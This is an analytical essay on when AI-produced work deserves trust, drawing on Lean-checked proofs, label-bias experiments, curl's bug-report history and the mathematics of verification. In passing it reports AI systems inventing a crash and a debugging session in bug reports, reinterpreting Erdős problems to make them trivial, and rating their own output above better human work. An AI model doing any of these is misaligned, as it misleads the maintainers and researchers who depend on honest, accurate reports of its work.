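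Thurston had a stake in the debate. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) explains, he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of intuition running ahead of proof. They complained in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling of what authors have and haven't proved. Readers need that labelling as well as understanding, and Lean is very good at providing it.

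David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, takes Thurston's idea further in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He argues that theorems were a proxy for new concepts, which are harder to measure. Proving a hard theorem nearly always required new concepts, so mathematicians could give jobs and prizes for theorems, which are fairly easy to judge, and get the concepts as well. He is known for solving a classical problem, but he thinks his real achievement was the definitions that made the solution possible. He had introduced them in a paper he never submitted to a journal.

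An AI can now prove a theorem without producing a concept anyone can use, so a proved theorem no longer shows that somebody had a good idea. Cover letters on Freelancer.com similarly became less reliable as evidence about applicants once a program could write them.

Bessis's main example is the startup Math Inc's formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, written in about 200,000 lines of Lean. People who work on Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, were angry. They had spent years on a version with clean, general definitions that other proofs could build on. Math Inc's version lacked such definitions, but the company got the credit for being first, so anyone else had less reason to finish the better version.

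Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer and an unintelligible one, which he calls "Mathslop". The name is harsh for results that a computer has verified, and he grants that they may have significant value.

This argument can look like special pleading, because, as Juhász observes, most mathematicians prized problem solving until AI became good at it, and the talk of problems as mere proxies spread afterwards. Bessis recognized this in April, when he imagined an AI lab producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year and warned that mathematicians who called it unintelligible would look like sore losers. The proof took seven months and was more than 16 million lines long.

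But Thurston made this argument more than thirty years ago, when computers posed no threat to his job. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) adds that mathematical communities have changed their focus over time, and that the high status of proving theorems is particular to the present day. Thurston's view could still be right even if mathematicians have been slow to act on it.

### Taking Lean's word for it

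The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims people have verified in Lean, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". By his own standard, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

The standard comes from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. Friedman borrows Bessis's example that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. Someone who tries to imagine a third crossing will fail, and that failure convinces them. Lean automates the same kind of scepticism, but a person who only reads the result hasn't tried to refute anything.

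Friedman is right that this is a form of reliance. Whether that reliance is a defect is a question about testimony, the philosophers' term for learning from what others say. David Hume held that people may trust a report when experience shows that reports of that kind are usually right. Thomas Reid thought that trusting what others say is as basic as trusting one's own senses, and needs no such support unless there is reason for doubt. On both views, people can know things on someone else's word, such as their own date of birth. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that modern research would be impossible without trusting others' word, because no scientist has all the evidence for the results they use.

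Mathematicians depend on each other in the same way. Thurston writes that he learned as a graduate student that people cite theorems without reading the full proofs. He was suspicious at first, but found that when he asked, somebody would explain the proof or send him to a person who could. If relying on others ruled out knowledge, most mathematicians would know only a small part of the mathematics they use.

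Unlike Lean, however, Thurston's colleagues could tell him why a theorem was true. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding it, so at first readers had no expert to ask for a full explanation. But a colleague's assurance that a proof is right is hard to test without redoing the work, while anyone with a suitable computer can rerun Lean's check. Fukui reports that dozens of people rebuilt the Riemann proof on their own machines within a day, and that several independently written checkers accepted it.

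That makes Lean's result more like a reading from an instrument than the word of an expert. Hume's approach suits it, because people can measure how often an instrument is right. Reid argued for trusting people by default, and his argument probably doesn't extend to a program.

Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis rely on others who ran the computations, just as most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem rely on others who read the proof. In 1993, Thurston used that proof to illustrate how quickly experts can accept an argument because of its main ideas. Questions from Nick Katz, one of the referees, then exposed a gap, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the next year. The experts were right that the approach would work, but they had accepted an unfinished proof.

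Friedman's objection is therefore a weak reason to doubt a checked theorem. It is better as advice to mathematicians, who gain understanding by trying to refute a claim themselves. Read that way, his argument is much the same as Thurston's.

### What referees checked

People who find machine checking inadequate are often comparing it with careful human reading. Fukui's history suggests that such reading was less common than outsiders suppose. He is a forensic psychiatrist who wrote the paper with Claude's help and decided not to submit it to a journal, but his account of refereeing draws on published work by historians and mathematicians.

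The first scientific journals appeared in 1665 and had no referees. Written referee reports began in the 1830s, and *Nature* has required them for every paper only since 1973. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson wrote that many papers in refereed journals, and he thought most, are not really refereed. Editors of leading mathematics journals told the researcher Christian Greiffenhagen that they judge a paper's importance first, and that the later check never guarantees that the paper is correct.

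Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. He concluded that such errors survive because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. He spent his last years working on computer-checked mathematics.

Some proofs are too long for referees to check fully. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it. Hales and his collaborators finished a formal proof in 2014.

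None of this refutes De Millo and colleagues, who saw refereeing as only an early stage. They trusted what the community does over the following years, and that has sometimes worked very well. Grigori Perelman never submitted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, and mathematicians accepted it after several teams wrote long accounts filling in the details.

But that kind of attention is rare. The 1979 paper cites an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and adds that most are ignored. An ordinary published theorem may have had one hurried referee and very few readers since. By contrast, Lean has checked every step of a proof it accepts, even if nobody has read it.

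Fukui lists five things that editors have asked referees to judge: whether the proof is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can follow it, and, indirectly, who deserves the credit. A proof assistant completely takes over the first, the job that referees of long proofs did worst. It also helps with the second, but people still have to judge everything except correctness.

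### When correctness is enough

People used to have to read a proof to check it, so they learned that a result was true and why it was true at the same time. A computer can now verify a proof before anyone understands it. Fukui calls the missing understanding an "understanding debt".

He thinks mathematicians need to understand and explain these proofs because methods spread only through people who understand them. Three days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration, partly to produce a version that people can read. But the Riemann hypothesis is an exceptionally attractive case. Explaining somebody else's minor theorem brings little credit, whoever proved it. Bessis once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and never wrote down the proof. He says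 that by claiming the result, he "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

When Lean accepts a proof that nobody can follow, how much the lack of understanding matters depends on what people want to do with the proof. A teacher can't explain it. A mathematician who wants to adapt its method to another problem still needs to know what made it work, and may be better off with a flawed proof that contains a clear idea.

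Someone who cites a lemma as one step in a longer argument only has to understand what it states and when it applies, not how anyone proved it. Lecture notes from MIT describe this as an advantage of Mathlib. Once a result is in the library, anyone can use it with confidence without fully understanding its proof, because Lean also checks that they apply it correctly.

In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, Campante (2026) asks what use knowledge is if humans can't understand it well enough to apply it. This lack of understanding is a serious problem when nobody can tell what a theorem says or where it applies, but a much smaller one when only the proof is obscure.

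Software users have always worked this way. De Millo and colleagues themselves mention a numerical method called Reverse Cuthill-McKee, which programmers used because it worked better than the older version, years before anyone could prove that it should. People can run a program knowing only that it works, but changing it takes more understanding. Somebody has to decide what the new version should do, and a proof about the old one may not hold after a single line has changed.

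Juhász defends AI mathematics by asking readers to imagine cancer researchers who turn down a cure because they would rather learn from running the experiments themselves. The comparison works well for results that people outside mathematics will use, since a patient needs the drug to work and doesn't need to know why. It works less well for a theorem whose only audience is a few dozen specialists, many of whom were probably already fairly sure it was true and hoped the proof would explain why.

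## Whether the discount is larger than the record warrants

Discounting work because of its source is an inference if the discount matches how often work of that kind turns out to be bad. It is prejudice to the extent that the discount is larger than that, or remains after a check that should have removed it. To tell the two apart, we need to measure how much people mark work down because an AI made it and how often AI work fails.

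Suppose 80% of human analyses and 70% of AI analyses of some kind are right. A reader who expects only 60% of the AI analyses to be right is discounting them by 20 points when the record supports 10. Now suppose one analysis from each source passes a check, and right analyses are ten times as likely to pass it as wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the human analysis is now about 98% likely to be right and the AI one about 96%. The evidence now supports a discount of only about 2 points, so a reader who still applies 20 is discounting the AI analysis far too much.

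Someone who doesn't dislike AI can still discount its output too heavily, for example because they learned an accurate figure two years ago and never updated it. They undervalue sound work just as a hostile reader would, but they will probably change their mind when they see newer figures.

### Changing only the label

Researchers usually measure the discount by giving people the same work, or the same description of it, with different labels. The results range from no detectable effect to a fairly large one, partly because the experiments measure different things.

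In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann measured trust in people and firms that used AI. They ran thirteen experiments in which only some participants learned about the AI use. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports more than 5,000 participants, while Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, reports more than 3,000. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that the AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell most when someone else revealed the AI use.

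According to the summary by OBHDP (2025), the journal that published the experiments, the cause was a loss of legitimacy, meaning that using AI for the task seemed improper. These figures don't show that anyone thought the work was worse. A student might think the AI's grades were perfectly accurate and still object that the professor hadn't read the essays, and no error rate could show whether that objection is too strong.

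The same problem affects *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese experiment in which 261 people read short texts and rated the supposed author. They rated the author again after being told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, although AI had written all of it. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence and warmth generally fell, most steeply for social and personal writing, and less among people who knew more about AI. But the texts included a thank-you letter and a note to a friend in hospital. The effort someone puts into such a letter is part of what it conveys, so learning that AI was involved is relevant to a reader's opinion of the sender.

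When researchers ask about accuracy instead, the effect looks smaller. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment in which 3,861 British adults saw an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. The participants came from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses, while most such experiments use volunteers. For about half of them, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in learning more about basic income. The label had no detectable effect on their support for the policy or their general worries about misinformation.

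Wang and colleagues also gave some participants a short explanation of generative AI beforehand. They expected this to strengthen the label's effect, but the explanation weakened it. It may have reassured people, or it may have led readers of the unlabelled article to suspect AI as well.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of author labels on how readers rated short fiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one, with a line crediting it to Claude, a line crediting it to a human writer called J. Taylor, or no author line. Each score averaged ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend on a seven-point scale. Stories credited to Taylor scored 4.72, those credited to Claude 4.52 and those with no author line 4.37, differences that could easily be due to chance.

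That result is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. The 0.20-point gap between the human and AI labels is about 3% of the scale's range, close to what Wang and colleagues found for accuracy. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take roughly 800 readers per label, but Todasco and Cesare had about 80. They also dropped 43 of their 300 participants for failing to remember who the author was supposed to be. Some readers may not care who wrote a 200-word story.

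The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed about two and a half hours for J. Taylor and six minutes for Claude. Readers who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more, and this was true even among those who thought Claude wrote it.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports the largest effect on judgments of the work itself. The study used 30 passages, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 different ways. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each of those 30 styles, and 556 people then chose which of two passages better matched the style.

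Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels, the figure fell to 47.8%, and with the labels swapped, it rose to 61.5%. Haverals and Martin report the difference between those last two figures, 13.7 percentage points, as the bias. Because this compares two opposite labelings, it is about twice the effect of either one compared with no labels.

Thirteen language models did the same task, and the labels changed their choices much more. They chose GPT-4's passages 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a difference of 34.3 points between correct and swapped labels. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the difference was 25.8 points. It therefore makes sense to remove the author line before using a model to grade work.

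### When the label is evidence

Participants in these experiments don't know that the researchers have kept the work the same. They see one version and can't be sure how good it is, so they may reasonably use the label as a clue. A simple model of such a reader is:

rating = w × (quality the reader perceives) + (1 − w) × (average quality the reader expects from that source)

The weight w runs from 0, when the reader can't judge the work at all, to 1, when its quality is obvious. Suppose a reader expects human articles to average 4 out of 5 for accuracy and AI articles to average 3, and that w is 0.8. She will rate the same article 0.2 points lower when it is labeled as AI-written, which is not a mistake if her expectations are correct. That difference is slightly larger than the gap that Wang and colleagues measured.

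A prejudiced reader could produce the same 0.2-point gap. That reader would behave differently from the first only if both could see the quality for themselves, because then only the prejudiced reader's gap would remain. Hardly any label experiments let readers do this, so a gap in the ratings alone can't show that readers are unfair.

The gap in trust in the British survey may even have been too small. Chatbots in mid-2024 often made up facts, so a reader who trusted ChatGPT's reporting nearly as much as a news organisation's probably trusted it too much. A study that finds no difference can mislead in the same way, because its readers might have trusted the AI more than they should have.

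Haverals and Martin come closest to ruling out that readers used the label sensibly. In their unlabelled comparison, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages, so the correct label pushed readers away from passages that others tended to prefer. But each reader saw only five pairs and didn't know which passages the group preferred. The human label also named Queneau, a famous author who invented the exercise, and it is reasonable to defer to him on the style of his own book. They found a similar swing with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those only on language models, so some of the 13.7-point swing among people could be respect for Queneau.

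### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would use work that is definitely right or wrong, and tell participants how often each source is right. Bug reports would work, because experts can establish beforehand which ones are correct. Participants would estimate the probability that each report is right and earn more for better estimates. They would have to be unable to judge the reports just by reading them.

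The researchers would vary two things besides the label. In one set of reports, half of those from each source would be right. In the other set, half of the human reports and a fifth of the AI reports would be right, and participants would know these shares. Some participants would also learn that a report had passed a check, and how much likelier right reports were to pass it than wrong ones. Someone who used the label only as evidence would then show these gaps, in percentage points, between human and AI reports:

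| Share of reports that are right | No check | Passed a 10-to-1 check | Passed a 1,000-to-1 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 50%, AI 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human 50%, AI 20% | 30 | about 20 | 0.3 |

Any larger gap would suggest prejudice, but people are bad at this kind of arithmetic and might get it wrong for any source. A control group should see the same reports and the same shares, with the sources called Team A and Team B. If participants mark down a source more when it is called "AI" than when it is called "Team B", bad arithmetic can't explain the difference.

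Participants might also disbelieve the figures they are given, especially if they have strong views about AI. Asking them at the end how many AI reports they think were right would help show whether they distrusted the figures or disliked the source.

### How people learn the wrong rate

Someone who uses the AI label only as evidence of quality still needs to know how good AI work usually is. Everyday experience is a poor guide because people often don't know which work was made by AI, and their guesses seem to make AI look worse.

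In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test from late 2024 in which 11,123 people judged which of 50 unlabelled pictures a human had made and named a favourite. AI had generated 26 of the pictures. People said that a human had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while other participants said this about the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for both AI-made and human-made pictures. Even among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, at least a third picked an AI-made favourite and believed that a person had made it.

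The data can't show whether people think a human made a picture because they like it, or like it because they think a human made it. Either way, they gave AI no credit for many of the AI pictures they enjoyed most, because they thought humans had made them.

Readers may also blame AI for bad work done by people. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic writing. Others had better evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Reviewers suspected AI in 13 of 37 critical reviews (35%) of books about generative AI, compared with fewer than 6% of reviews in any other category. Those books may contain more AI text, but Dibia couldn't establish whether they do. If readers credit people with good AI work and blame AI for bad human work, their impression of AI will be worse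 than its record, even if they formed it honestly.

### What happened at curl

A measured record avoids this problem. One of the fullest comes from curl, the data-transfer program whose maintainers had so much trouble with AI-written bug reports. Billions of devices run curl, so people look hard for vulnerabilities, or bugs an attacker could exploit. The maintainers examine each report and decide whether it describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, has published the results as they came in.

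#### The flood

In 2019 curl began a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. For several years more than 15% of the reports were confirmed as real. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the share had fallen to about 5% for the first half of 2025. About a fifth of the submissions were obvious AI slop, and he suspected that AI was behind many of the other bad ones. One report in his later slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a fault in a function that didn't exist. The reported crash never happened, and the debugging session offered as proof was invented.

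Stenberg asked people to say whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a Linux news site that covered one of his talks. Bans failed because people could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. He thought money was the main attraction, since the bounty paid up to $10,000 for a critical flaw and every submitter claimed to have found one.

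Good reports made with AI had also started to arrive. In *A new breed of analyzers* (October 2025), Stenberg described the first one that seemed to have used AI to find a real security problem in curl. Researchers using AI code analysis tools from two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, sent him long lists of possible faults. The team had worked through all 809 possible faults by 17 October 2025, according to that day's issue of *Daniel's week*, his regular email to subscribers. About 15% were real problems, though not necessarily vulnerabilities, which means about 120 fixes.

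Good and bad reports both kept coming in December. In *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had been found with AI tools. In the 20 December issue, he counted twelve new submissions on HackerOne, the platform that handled the bounty, and the team had confirmed none of them. Other reports that week were good, and some had come by email. Someone who judged AI by the HackerOne queue alone would have concluded that it was useless at finding bugs.

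#### The recovery

Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports and left HackerOne at the end of January 2026, then returned to the platform in March without restoring the payments. By April the slop had gone. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that almost all of them used AI. Yet 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI reports became common.

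It is hard to say how much of this came from better models and how much from ending the bounty, which had given people more reason to send in invented flaws. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Rewards can't fully explain the earlier flood either, because other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, hadn't had a similar rise.

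Good reports took longer to handle than bad ones. According to Stenberg's October slides, the maintainers needed hours or days to understand a report and decide whether it described a vulnerability, though the fix was usually quick. In a May post quoted by Willison, Stenberg said more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July so the team could rest.

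The results also depended heavily on the tool. On 24 August, Stenberg reported that Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. Aisle then sent 29 reports, six of which became published vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort was writing for Aisle, which sells the tool, but Stenberg's account is just as favourable. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), he credited the company with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person had found, and praised the skilled people who backed up the tool's findings.

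Anthropic's tools could still find flaws in curl after the empty list. Three weeks later, an Anthropic researcher used a new scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine that was uploading a file.

#### Late 2026

The October release came with 24 published vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 16 October 2026). About ten reports a day arrived over the following week (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). The team decided to handle all but the serious ones in public so that outsiders could help (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

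*ignore the slop* (2026) responds to people who objected to AI and advised ignoring the slop. It says that slop reports had practically disappeared since the spring, though every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. It declines to call these reports slop because they were usually accurate, though much too long. Following the advice would have meant ignoring all of them, including the one about the flaw that could let a server run its own code, so the discount was clearly far larger than the record supported.

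In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the curl team found five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs and one to be completely wrong. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about.

Only 11% of the claims were right as stated, but 91% pointed to a real problem. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He also pointed out that many of the bugs were theoretical and had never caused a user any trouble. He said he might reconsider taking part if later batches were as trivial.

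Eight more reports arrived in the week before *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026, and none was a confirmed vulnerability. By *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, the scanner had sent another 25 findings, all of low severity, which the team set aside until after its next release. The team already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce with that release, due on 9 December.

### Mathematics and office work

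Records from other fields look quite different. In early 2026, Google DeepMind published an unusually careful count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, by Feng, Trinh and colleagues. An AI system attempted 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. The system checked its own answers and kept only those that seemed right. Human experts then graded 200 of the answers it kept.

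The experts found that 137 of the 200, or 68.5%, were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them interpreted the question in a way Erdős hadn't intended, often one that made it trivial. Only 13, or 6.5%, addressed the problem he intended, and eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

A mathematician who received one of those 200 answers would have been right to doubt it, even though it had passed an AI check. But the count covers only one system at one time, writing proofs in ordinary language that no proof assistant had checked. It would have been a very bad guide to the reliability of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced later the same year.

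The count also has no good human equivalent. Mathematicians try many ideas on a hard problem and discard most of them in private, so nobody knows what share would survive expert grading. Comparing every answer an AI produces with the papers people choose to publish makes the AI look worse than a fair comparison would.

The discount looks better founded in tests that the research group Epoch AI ran in November 2026. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, its staff hand-graded six recent models on tasks drawn from their own jobs. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

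Some results were better. Two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI's favourable assessment of its own report is weak evidence that the report is good. The tasks and standards came from one organisation, but the results are recent and give managers some evidence for still reading an AI's research report more sceptically than an employee's.

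### Choosing the comparison

The reasonable discount depends on which record a reader compares the work with, and most work fits several. A bug report to curl might be grouped with all AI writing, all AI bug reports, reports from Aisle, or reports that include a working demonstration of the fault. Each group has a different success rate. The most useful group is usually the narrowest one with enough cases to give a reliable rate.

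That second condition matters because narrowing a group can quickly leave few cases in it. Five confirmed vulnerabilities out of 45 is 11%, but if those 45 were typical of a much larger number of reports, the rate across all of them could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. We therefore can't tell from this batch alone whether Anthropic's scanner did worse than the 15% curl had come to expect. Likewise, if each report has a 15% chance of being a vulnerability, a week of eight reports will contain none about 27% of the time.

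The share of reports that are confirmed also depends on which flaws are left to find. Several AI tools had searched curl before the November batch, and the team had fixed the flaws those tools found, so the remaining ones were fewer and harder to spot. The team had also become stricter about what it called a vulnerability. Either change could lower the share of confirmed reports even while the scanner was improving.

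Who sent the work also matters. Aisle had skilled people examine what its tool found, while many bounty hunters seem to have forwarded whatever a chatbot gave them. In October 2026, Stenberg complained about people submitting AI-written changes to curl's code with long explanations that he suspected they didn't understand. Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. A maintainer probably learns more from knowing that the sender has tested a fault than from knowing that an AI found it.

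At curl, the AI label no longer helps maintainers tell good reports from bad ones. If every report involves AI, they all carry the same label, and there are no current human reports to compare them with. The best human benchmark is the record from before the flood of AI reports, when a little over 15% of reports were real. AI-assisted reports had matched that rate by April 2026, so maintainers had no reason by then to trust them less than the human reports of a few years earlier.

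People who formed their view of AI bug reports in 2024 will badly misjudge them now, because Stenberg hadn't yet seen AI find a single real security problem in curl. Even the mid-2025 rate of 5% is now misleading. Suppose a report passes a check that correct reports are ten times as likely to pass as wrong ones. At the 5% rate, it has about a 34% chance of being right. At the April 2026 rate of 15%, the chance is about 64%, but a reader still using the old rate would call the report probably wrong.

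Even Stenberg, who reads these reports almost every day, guessed too low. In April he guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. It had already published 45 by the 18 September issue of *Daniel's week*, and October's 24 and the 19 due in December bring the total to 88.

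## How strong a check must be to justify belief

Few kinds of AI work have a record as complete as curl's. A strong enough check can make up for a less complete record, but how strong it must be depends on the base rate, how many attempts the source made and how serious a mistake would be.

### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei describes many tasks like this, but also some that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

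An unreliable producer can still be useful when its output is much easier to check than to produce. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, makes this point about AI, using the example of differential equations, which describe how quantities change. Students learn tricks for solving them, often without learning why the tricks work. This does little harm, because anyone can substitute a proposed solution into the equation and see whether it fits.

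Some answers are hard to check on their own but easy to check with a certificate, which is extra material the producer supplies for that purpose. Suppose a program has to seat 30 wedding guests at two tables so that nobody sits with an enemy. If it finds a seating plan, the plan is its own certificate. If it reports that no such plan exists, the hosts can't practically check this by hand by trying every way to split the guests, because there are more than 500 million.

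But the program can also point to five guests who form a ring, each an enemy of the next and the last an enemy of the first. Guests around the ring have to alternate between tables, so the fifth ends up at the same table as the first, who is an enemy. The hosts can confirm the answer by checking five pairs of enemies. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) use the mathematical version of this problem as their first example. They stress that the hosts only need to understand why such a ring rules out a plan, not how the program found the ring or why there is always one when no plan exists.

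Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the paper, came to this idea through a bug. Their software library, LEDA, included a program that decided whether a network could be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw that way, along with a drawing that did it. Users had believed such verdicts partly because the method behind the program was known to be correct. This source evidence misled them because the programmer had implemented the method incorrectly. Mehlhorn and Näher then made the program give a certificate with every answer.

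A certificate shifts some of the work of checking back to the producer, and its design affects how much. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) reports that early certificates from programs that solve logic problems were very easy to check but hard to produce, while modern ones are easy to produce but harder to check.

Many claims have no certificate, though, and some have one that covers only part of the claim. Wei mentions the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. Anyone can check that a proposed arrangement fits, but this doesn't rule out a smaller hexagon. Wei adds that people can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a set of tests, but nobody can write an answer key for next year's elections. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that a reliable automatic check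 gives strong grounds for belief, but only in fields that have one.

### A check that works on anyone's answer

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose someone supplies a matrix C and claims that it equals A times B, where:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]

The last entry of C should be 50. Freivalds' test can reveal the error without working out AB. It picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the list it gets with C times r. (Multiplying a matrix by a list means multiplying each entry in a row by the matching entry in the list and adding the results, for every row.) If C is AB, the two lists always agree.

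With two columns there are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | exposes the error |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | exposes the error |

The test therefore misses this error half the time, and it misses any wrong C at most half the time. We can see why from any wrong entry of C and the digit of r that multiplies its column. If the other digits of r stay fixed, changing this digit from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides, in that entry's row, by exactly the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both before and after, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error.

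Each round uses a fresh random r and has at least a one-half chance of catching a wrong C. The probability that twenty rounds all miss the error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. This bound holds whether C came from a mathematician, an AI or someone trying to cheat, as long as r is chosen after C is fixed.

The test saves no work on matrices this small. But multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the usual way takes about a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take about 60 million.

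### What an accepted answer is worth

Most checks are much weaker than this. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 (5%) are right, and a check accepts 475 (95%) of the right ones. If its false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts, is 10%, it also accepts 950 of the 9,500 wrong ones, and an accepted output is only 33% likely to be right. If the false-accept rate is 0.1%, the check accepts only about ten wrong outputs, and an accepted output is 98% likely to be right.

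This is Bayes' rule again. If p is the base rate, t is the share of right outputs that the check accepts and f is its false-accept rate, then:

chance that an accepted output is right = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

With t at 95%, this gives:

| Base rate | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% | 98% | 99.998% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% | 99.9% |

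If a check's false-accept rate (the share of wrong outputs it accepts) is about as high as the base rate of correct outputs, an accepted output is roughly as likely to be wrong as right. When only 5% of outputs are correct, the false-accept rate must be about 0.26% or lower for an accepted output to be 95% likely to be right.

Once someone has seen the result of a check in the last column, learning who produced the work tells them almost nothing more about whether it is right. Philosophers say that such a check nearly "screens off" the source.

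Wrongly rejecting good work undermines trust in what passes much less than wrongly accepting bad work does. If only 5% of outputs were right, and a check accepted half of those and 0.1% of the wrong ones, an accepted output would still be 96% likely to be right.

The false-accept rate can also depend on who or what produced the answer. Casting out nines, an old test for multiplication, is an example. To check that 12 × 34 = 408, the test adds up the digits of each number until one digit is left. This turns 12 into 3 and 34 into 7. Their product, 21, becomes 3, and so does 408, so the answer passes. The test misses any error that is a multiple of 9, which is about one in nine if errors are random. But swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so the test also accepts 480, and its false-accept rate is 100% for clerks whose only mistake is swapping digits.

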